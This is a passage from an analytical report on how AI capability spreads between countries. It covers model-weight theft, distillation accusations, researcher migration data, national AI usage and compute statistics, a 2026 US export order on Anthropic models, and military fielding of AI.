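The difference between the top two levels matters most for competition between great powers. RAND describes the highest-priority operations as using about a thousand experts over several years, with budgets of up to $1 billion. A company at SL3 might reasonably claim to be secure against criminals, but it should expect to lose its weights to a major state that seriously wants them. SL5 would require years of work and probably government help, and its restrictions would slow the company's own researchers.

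In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted it on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked an older model from the French company Mistral. These are the best-known public leaks of weights, and neither involved foreign spies or the most advanced model of the time. The most prominent espionage case concerns know-how rather than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres. He had been building ties with Chinese companies while still at Google. Successful theft of weights might never become public, since the thief would keep quiet and the victim might not notice.

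A theft would close the gap only briefly. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when it steals the leader's best model. Its lag falls to zero that day, then grows by a month every month, because the leader keeps improving while the follower needs seven months to train its own model to the stolen model's level. To keep the lag below three months, the follower would need to steal a new model every three months.

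The stolen model would also help the follower develop its own models. It could generate unlimited training data, including the output probabilities that paying customers cannot see, and the leader could not cut off access. If this reduced the compute the follower needed by two-thirds, its seven-month lag would settle at about four months. A follower that already distils would gain less. A thief might also get a model that the leader has not released, and so overtake the public frontier for a few months. If that model were good at hacking and the thief had the chips to run it, a few months could be long enough to do real harm.

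### Who makes the accusations

Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to tighten export controls. In its February announcement, it wrote that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. On that reasoning, Anthropic could count weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and explain strong ones by copying. The controls may be working even if Chinese companies are copying, but Anthropic can't use China's success to support the controls without estimating how much copying helped, and it has not given an estimate.

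Anthropic's commercial interest in the accusation is less clear. When it accused Alibaba, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings, told Osmonbekov (2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*) that the accusation could make the company look strategically important, but that investors would probably worry more about whether competitors could copy its products and erode its profits. Anthropic was at least not simply advertising, because the accusation meant admitting that its main asset is easy to copy.

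The July letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese developers, and Hugging Face depends on a steady supply of open models. The US agencies are not a fully independent check on the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for the investigation and probably supplied some of the evidence.

No court has tested the accusations of distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former US official, said that existing export rules do not cover it because sending questions to a model does not export the model. In a lawsuit, the accused companies could demand the logs and challenge the attribution, and the accusers could demand training records.

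If outsiders could examine the logs, they could establish who sent the requests and how many, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Only the accused companies know which answers they trained on and how much their models improved as a result. These companies could measure the benefit by training two small models, one with the American models' outputs and one without, and then publish the difference.

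## Career and publication data: how people and know-how move

A follower that downloads a rival's weights or trains on its models' answers still has to learn how to run a large training project. Some of that knowledge is written down in papers, code and internal reports, though papers mostly report the method that worked and leave out the failures that led to it. The rest is tacit, and a team picks it up by running large experiments. For example, an engineer who has supervised several big training runs learns which strange readings come from a failing chip and which are signs that the whole run is going wrong.

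Knowledge can be secret without being tacit. For example, a company's unpublished code is written down, and a thief can copy it in minutes. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when experienced people work alongside others, so it crosses borders when they take jobs abroad. Some of it is held across a team, because nobody understands every part of a large training system, so an engineer who leaves takes only part of it.

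### Rebuilding a system from the outside

Competent teams have sometimes made a lot of progress using only public information. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 at a competition in late 2020, but at first disclosed only the outline of the design. Within seven months, an academic team came close to matching it without knowing the detailed architecture, the formulas that scored its errors during training, or the training methods. The team published its system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that RoseTTAFold took half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

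OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later. Anson Ho of Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks, but this is hearsay. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so both intervals understate OpenAI's lead.

Ho suggests that a "four minute mile" effect speeds up replication. Once one company has succeeded, the others know that the problem has a solution and put more effort into finding it. Suppose a team has eight approaches to try and thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them works. After six failures, the chance that one of the last two works is only 20%, and the team's manager might reasonably stop. If a rival has already shown that one of the eight works, each of the last two has a 50% chance after the same six failures,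 and the manager should carry on.

A release can also show rivals which approaches are worth trying. o1 visibly spent longer on hard questions, which pointed other developers towards training models to reason at length. In the example, if each attempt takes three months, narrowing the list from eight approaches to two cuts the expected search time from 13.5 months to 4.5.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 probably make replication look easier than it usually is, because teams that fail to copy a system seldom publish the attempt. Ho cites a broader measure from an economics paper, in which a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for technical ability, but the result suggests that firms benefit substantially from their competitors' research and still need to do their own.

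### Less publication at the frontier

Leading companies have become more secretive since AlphaFold 2. DeepMind released the code for that system with the paper. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code for six months and then gave it only to academics. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Under the lag formula, a six-month delay adds just under three months to the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

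It is hard to say how much know-how has become private. Mertens and colleagues estimate that companies' own techniques explain about 14% of the variation in models' scores, but their estimate covers only models released up to March 2025. Secrets also leak because researchers gossip and change employers.

Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs to process long texts, and a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that grades each answer against others to the same question. American companies can use both for free. Researchers also move in both directions, for example between OpenAI and Mistral. As long as followers publish in detail and leaders don't, written knowledge spreads more easily to leaders than from them, and followers depend more on hiring people or rediscovering methods themselves.

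### Where the top researchers work

Most studies of AI talent count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* calls these researchers "top-tier", roughly the best 20% of AI researchers, and calls those with papers chosen for oral presentation the "most elite", roughly the best 2%. It defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, regardless of citizenship. It also counts doctoral students, listing them under the university where they are studying.

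MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former research arm, sampled papers at random for 2019 and 2022. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a much larger count for 2025 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment. Ma and Yang used career histories that researchers had entered on the conference's submission website.

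| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | over 10,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |

The first two samples have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The changes for the United States and China are too large to be explained by chance, but the slight gains that MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports for Britain and South Korea could be. The third count covers fewer than half of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, and those with complete online histories may not be typical. Carnegie China gives slightly different figures for 2022, 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in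 Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

The conference more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so the number of researchers in the United States could rise even as the American share fell. If authorship grew in line with the number of papers, then based on Carnegie China's figures, the number of researchers rose by about 60% in the United States and more than tripled in China.

China's gain comes mostly from people who never left. In 2019, 37% of authors with a Chinese first degree were at Chinese institutions and 56% at American ones. By 2025 nearly 70% had stayed in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Since 57% of all authors took their first degree in China, those who stayed make up about 40% of the total, which is almost the whole of China's share. Very few top researchers in China can therefore have taken their first degree elsewhere. The Straits Times'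 *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) similarly reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey.

Researchers elsewhere have also become less mobile. MacroPolo found that 42% of top-tier researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. Nearly all Indian researchers had gone abroad in 2019, but a fifth stayed in 2022. Europe kept 60% of its talent in 2025, while the United States kept 89%.

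Counting researchers at the conference is a poor way to judge who could train a frontier model. A first-year doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much as the head of a training team, and the engineers who keep thousands of chips running may never publish at all. The leading companies' secrecy distorts the count further. Google employed more of these researchers than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST held the top three places in 2025. Part of that change may only mean that Google's staff publish less, in which case the table understates American strength at the leading companies, where it matters most.

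### Who stays and who returns

Following the same people over time gives a better idea of how much expertise moves. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were then at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still in training.

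With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to China could be from about 5% to 18%. Even 18% would be well short of a mass return, despite years of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. But everyone in the sample had reached the United States by 2019, so the result does not measure how many younger researchers decided not to come.

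Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers through OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and 80 had been affiliated with one in the United States. Most of those 80 are now in China. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had careers recorded entirely in China, so this core team has more foreign experience than the full list.

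Johnston and Zegart's sample can't establish their conclusion that American institutions train researchers who then leave, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. A Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is the better estimate of how many leave. Johnston and Zegart's data are more useful for showing that a company close to the frontier can find most of its staff at home.

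OpenAlex has probably merged the records of some people who share a name, which would exaggerate DeepSeek's American ties. The 2025 study lists authors whose latest affiliation was a drug company or a children's hospital in Boston. It puts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although published biographies place his education and career in China. OpenAlex would also miss anyone who studied abroad without publishing. Not every author is a researcher, since DeepSeek credited 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff on its V3 paper.

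### Visas and exit permits

Both governments have made it harder for AI researchers to move. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. Frontier companies could afford the fee, which is less than a third of a junior researcher's yearly pay at OpenAI or Anthropic, but many universities and start-ups could not. More Chinese graduate students in science are staying at home, which Carnegie China attributes partly to visa rules that have tightened especially for them and partly to better jobs in China.

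China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offers generous research grants, but these have so far had little effect on the 30-to-1 imbalance. It has had some success in attracting scientists from America. At least 85 have moved to Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, according to a CNN count carried by ABC17 News, but that figure covers all fields and includes only a little more than half a dozen AI experts.

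China has also restricted foreign travel by some AI workers. In April 2026 it demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The following month, Bloomberg Law reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). China had long applied such limits to academics and state employees, but rarely to employees of private companies.

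Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who break technology import and export regulations. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. Taiwan's Newtalk, summarising the Bloomberg report, noted that the curbs are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear how many families they cover.

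The Chinese limits may keep some know-how from reaching American companies, but they could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, since they might not be able to leave again. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating. Ma thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

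American visa limits reduce the number of people who could learn in American laboratories and take that experience to China, but they also leave more of China's best graduates working for Chinese companies. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (CNA, 2026), a Singapore-based analyst named Li expects well-connected founders and elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder, which Li says stops the movement of tacit knowledge.

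### How much one move transfers

A career record gives an employer and a date, but not what the person knew, how much of it a new employer could use, or whether confidentiality agreements kept them from sharing it. It also misses conversations at conferences and moves between companies in the same country, which may be how most know-how spreads within China.

Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which now makes the best open-weight model. A headcount gives him the same weight as a returning professor whose work has nothing to do with language models. But he finished his doctorate in 2019, before anyone had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, so he can't have brought back a recipe for one. He may have brought research skill, contacts and a reputation that helped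 him raise more than a billion dollars, while Moonshot learned to train large models mostly by doing it. DeepSeek's records also suggest that its researchers gained general skills in America rather than a particular lab's recipe. The 49 authors with American ties in the first study had been at 65 different institutions, mostly universities, and no institution accounted for more than three of them.

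The lag formula gives a rough upper limit on how much time a follower could save by hiring someone from a frontier company. A year of perfect secrecy adds five months to the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, so a recruit who knew every secret method and could teach them immediately would save the follower those five months. No single employee knows that much, and the knowledge goes out of date quickly. If methods become three times as efficient each year, someone who left the leader a year ago knows methods that need three times as much compute as the leader's current ones to build the same model.

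## Usage and investment data: what other countries can use and build

Very few countries could hire a team that has trained a frontier model, and fewer could supply it with enough chips. Most of the world uses AI through a foreign company's service or a downloaded model. Use has spread quickly in these ways, but the ability to build large models has not.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the widest set of national figures. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the company starts from anonymous records of more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts them for other devices, internet access and population.

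On this measure, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The United States came 21st with 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3% (the Thai news site RYT9, 2026). If Ding is right that states become powerful through wide use of general-purpose technologies, 21st is a poor result for the country with the best models. But Microsoft counts a student who asks for one poem the same as an engineer who works with AI all day, so its ranking is a weak measure of productive use.

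South Korea's share rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, faster than any other country's. Microsoft attributes much of the rise to models that handle Asian languages better, and notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5. Models have also improved in Japanese. GPT-3.5 scored 50% on a general knowledge test in Japanese, 20 points below its English score, while GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version. If Microsoft's explanation is right, a model released in the United States can raise AI use in South Korea within months.

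The measure leaves out AI features built into other software and has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Microsoft uses the regional average for countries with too little data for their own estimate.

Official surveys sometimes differ widely from Microsoft's estimates. Microsoft put AI use at 28.7% in Denmark and 27.8% in Italy in late 2025. When Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked people directly that year, about 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians said they had used generative AI in the previous three months. Neither faulty memory nor Eurostat's age range, which runs to 74, explains a difference that large. Small differences in Microsoft's ranking probably mean very little.

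### Whether poorer countries are catching up

Microsoft says that the gap between rich and poor countries is widening. Its own numbers support that only if one measures the gap in percentage points:

| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
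| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North ÷ South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period, so the ratio between them hardly changed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The gap in percentage points can still widen when poorer countries grow faster. If use rises from 2% to 4% in one country and from 40% to 44% in another, the gap grows from 38 to 40 points.

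Internet access accounts for a good part of the difference. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing Microsoft's early-2026 figures by those shares implies that 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI, a ratio of 1.3. This calculation is partly circular because Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates. iAfrica notes that the African figures, such as 10.1% for Nigeria and 8.7% for Kenya, also come from a model, not a headcount.

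Anthropic's figures measure how much people use Claude, but they cover no other company's models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6 and India at 0.27, so the average working-age Singaporean used Claude about 17 times as much as the average working-age Indian. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that India was nevertheless among the top five countries in total use.

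Anthropic found that, across countries, 1% more income per head goes with 0.7% more use of Claude. A country ten times as rich would therefore use it about five times as much. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship disappears among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income is therefore useful for comparing Singapore with Nigeria, but it is little help in predicting which of two middle-income countries will take up AI faster.

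The gap between countries in Claude use has grown slightly. According to Anthropic (2026), the top 20 countries' share of the sum of all countries' per-person use rose from 45% to 48% between November 2025 and February 2026. Early users may also keep an advantage. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, even after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. They may have improved with practice, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

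### Who can host or train a large model

Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins call countries "Compute North" if their public cloud data centres have chips suited to training advanced models, and "Compute South" if they have older chips better suited to running models. The remaining countries are "compute deserts". In a 2025 count, they found AI data centres of this kind in only 32 countries. American companies operated 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so firms from two countries ran 95% of them.

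The count covers places where customers can rent chips from nine large cloud companies. It omits private clusters and government supercomputers, and it treats a site with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The rest of the world's share is even smaller when measured by computing power. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, which leaves 10% for about 190 other countries.

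More countries can train a respectable model than can train a leading one. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) listed seven countries with models at or near the frontier (the United States, China, South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel) and put Israel last, 11 months behind. Other researchers count only the United States and China because they set a higher threshold for compute. Segal cites a count of "notable" models in 2024, with 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

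Governments have announced large projects to change this. The table compares some of them with Colossus 2, which had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. The comparison assumes that planned sites use Nvidia chips equivalent to 2.5 H100s each.

| Project | Announced size | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (May 2025) | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts first | about 1,000,000 | 86% |
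| South Korean government and companies, with Nvidia (October 2025) | 260,000 chips over several years | 650,000 | 56% |
| Each planned EU "gigafactory" (February 2025) | 100,000 chips | 250,000 | 22% |
| India's subsidised public pool (late 2025) | 38,000 chips of several kinds | under 40,000 | about 3% |
| Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer (running since January 2025) | 6,128 chips | about 6,000 | 0.5% |

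These are mostly plans, and the frontier will have advanced before anyone completes them. A European gigafactory that opened in early 2028 would have about a twentieth of the computing power projected for the largest site by then. With compute growing fivefold and methods improving threefold a year, a twentyfold deficit corresponds to a lag of about 13 months under the lag formula, assuming Europe also had the staff and the deficit stopped growing.

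Europe's wider plans are slow too. Proposed EU legislation would triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years, after 18 to 24 months of negotiation, DigiconAsia reports. Capacity would grow by 17–25% a year, while worldwide sales of AI computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. This comparison somewhat understates Europe's growth in computing power, because data-centre capacity usually means electrical power and newer chips do more with each watt. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) adds that the EU has already scaled down its gigafactory plans.

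Spending on AI is just as unequal. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported that Japan's government would spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic AI model, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay nearly that much each month, $1.25 billion, to rent one cluster from xAI.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, but they need American permission to buy Nvidia's best chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of them each. A full order by either company would provide slightly more computing power than Huawei's Horinger campus has.

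Running a model is much easier than training one. Kimi K3's weights fit in the memory of three standard servers, each with eight H200 chips, the type used in Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 could in principle hold about 250 copies, each serving many people at once, but it could not realistically train Kimi K3's successor.

### The American order of June 2026

A country that relies on a foreign company's service depends on that company and on that company's government. The order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best test of this dependence so far, because it applied to allies as well as rivals.

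An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

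Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access to the models too, because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are. Once companies have such controls, Washington could cut off foreigners without angering American customers, and would have less reason to restore their access quickly.

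European politicians of very different views drew the same lesson. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI an infrastructure that others can unplug, and Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally demanded more support for Mistral (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The European Commission's response was milder. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, worried more about precedent. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

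American organisations regained access first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some of them. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including for deemed exports (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

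The company also promised to give American agencies earlier access to models that matter for national security, share threat reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for their tests. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The episode therefore left Anthropic closer to its own government, and foreign customers had no part in the terms.

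AI Frontiers argued at the time that Europe had lost little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale, open models were only months behind, and few European public services relied heavily on American models. It correctly predicted that the order would not last, because a ban on foreign staff would have stopped Anthropic from developing new models.

Cybersecurity was the exception. The EU got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations did. About seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is at least comparable to Mythos at hacking. European defenders therefore missed about two of the seven months they could have spent fixing flaws before anyone could download such a tool. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models during 2027 to match the best closed models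 of December 2026, so defenders will again have limited time to fix flaws before comparable tools are public.

A supplier can also block some uses of a model without any formal order. Martin writes that in December 2026 Anthropic barred all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Segal suggests that companies might cut off weaker states on their own initiative, for example in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

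### What a downloaded copy protects

How much users lose when they are cut off from a model depends on the best model they can still get. In June that was another American model, released only weeks earlier, so the loss was small. If the US government barred foreigners from every closed American model, they would have to use open-weight models, which would set them back about four to seven months, plus the time needed to switch. A country without enough chips to run those models would lose more.

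A downloaded model also falls further behind as newer ones are released. Suppose a country downloads a model four months behind the frontier and then gets nothing newer. If the length of task that leading models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's model can handle tasks 2.2 times as long as the copy can on the day of the download, and about 22 times as long a year later. That gap will matter to a government defending its networks against people with newer models, though not to an office that uses the copy to translate forms.

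Most governments would probably do well to pay for the best closed model and keep a recent open one ready on machines they control. This costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing access to the closed model would then set them back only months. The arrangement works only as long as someone keeps publishing strong open-weight models, and for now the best ones are Chinese.

### Two ways of exporting AI

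In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad in complete packages. Groups of companies bid to supply chips, data systems, models, security and applications together, and federal agencies can help with loans and guarantees. The buyer gets a working system from the strongest suppliers, but each layer depends on American companies and law.

China's most successful AI exports are model weights that foreigners can run without a contract and services that cost little to use. DeepSeek has done especially well where American companies' services are unavailable or expensive. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* estimated DeepSeek's share at 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and its use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has little data on Russia, so only the broad pattern deserves much trust.

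Countries can combine parts of the rival Chinese and American offers. China gives away good models but has few chips to export, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home. America dominates the supply of chips, but its best models are closed. A buyer can run Chinese weights on American hardware, as Singapore can with its version of Qwen. Singaporeans are also among the heaviest users of Claude, a closed American model.

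The American government sells complete packages abroad, but its own policies have at times undercut that offer. It cut foreigners off from the best model in June 2026, and since November it has required licences to ship advanced chips to several South-East Asian countries. China's offer carries a similar risk, because Beijing could still restrict open releases and customers have no contract that entitles them to the next model.

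### Equal states or two blocs

Some argue that diffusion equalises states, since anyone can soon use what only the leader had, while others argue that it divides the world into clients of America and clients of China. The usage data support the first view only for capabilities that have been around for a while. A user in Nairobi can download a model as good as the best American models of a few months ago, but Kenya's rate of use is far below Singapore's, and the ratio between usage rates in rich and poor countries has barely changed since early 2025.

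The claim about blocs is stronger for hardware than for models. American and Chinese companies run nearly all of the rentable AI sites in the Oxford count, and moving to different chips is slow and expensive, but a customer can often switch from Claude to Kimi by changing a few lines of code. Belarus and Russia look like members of a Chinese bloc, but American companies had mostly left those markets for other reasons. Elsewhere, firms choose by price and quality, and many use both countries' models on the same day. Most states depend on both American and Chinese suppliers, which gives them some room to bargain.

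Some of them have more leverage, because American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chip factories. AI Frontiers argues that such states could jointly insist on access to frontier models in return. But a ban on new Dutch machines would hurt American AI only after months or years, because the factories could keep using the machines they have. Halting Korean memory exports would work faster, since chipmakers need memory for every processor they ship, but Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their best customers. The American letter, by contrast, took effect the same evening and did the United States almost no harm.

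## Military records: from having a model to fielding it

An armed force that can buy or download a good model still has a lot of work to do before the model helps it fight. In an interview for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig said that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well forces assimilate it. The time this takes varies widely. Small teams in Ukraine and Russia have put new drone software into combat within months, while the Pentagon needed nine years to bring its main AI system to an entire service.

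### The work between a model and a weapon

Suppose a brigade wants a language model to read its drone pilots' reports and suggest targets for its guns. Secret military networks have no connection to the internet, so the brigade can't use a company's website. Engineers have to install the model on approved computers inside the network, and if the model is closed, its developer has to agree.

The model then needs data, such as maps, old reports and the positions of friendly units. Robert Shaffer of US Space Command, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, said "the toughest challenge" was adoption, by which he meant getting AI into the right secure network and giving it the data it needs. Andy Ziskin, a senior US Army data scientist, told a conference run by AFCEA, a defence technology association, that the data the army would like to model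 often doesn't exist.

Engineers also have to connect the model to radios, sensors and the computers that aim the guns, which different companies may have built decades apart. Testers measure how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, and what it does when the enemy jams a signal or plants a false report. Commanders write doctrine, including rules on who may approve a target. Finally, officers have to train with the system until they know when to distrust it.

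Some of this work can be done in parallel, and much of it has to be done only once. A brigade that replaces last year's model with a better one keeps its network, data and connections, and mainly has to repeat the testing. The first system may therefore take years to field and its replacement only weeks.

### Maven and the Pentagon's chatbots

The best-documented American case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets. Five and a half years later, an official blamed Congress for delaying the project's handover to the agencies that would run it (Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In May 2024, Palantir won a contract to bring Maven to thousands of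 users at five combatant commands (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

Maven's use grew much faster after that. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands only in October (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). But 100,000 users are only about 3% of the Pentagon's roughly three million military and civilian staff, and the count doesn't measure how many users rely on Maven for real decisions.

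The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found some of the reasons for the slow start. It reported in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and in December that the Pentagon had not defined which of its staff counted as its AI workforce. Those findings are three years old, and the Pentagon has since made AI a much higher priority.

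General-purpose chatbots should be easier to field than AI that aims weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a portal called GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that new models reach the department within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon announced xAI's Grok for the portal in December and ChatGPT in February. Both became available there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so staff waited about eight months for Grok and almost seven for ChatGPT. Some units may have had these models sooner through other programmes.

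A delay of eight months is as long as the longer estimates of China's lag in models. The lag between two armed forces is roughly

fielded lag = model lag + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

If American forces need eight months to get a model that is already on sale, and a rival whose models are six months behind needs only two, both forces get equally good models on the same day. But if both need eight months, the rival's forces are still six months behind. Slow fielding on both sides delays the military effect of a lead without shrinking it, and the lead disappears only if the follower fields faster.

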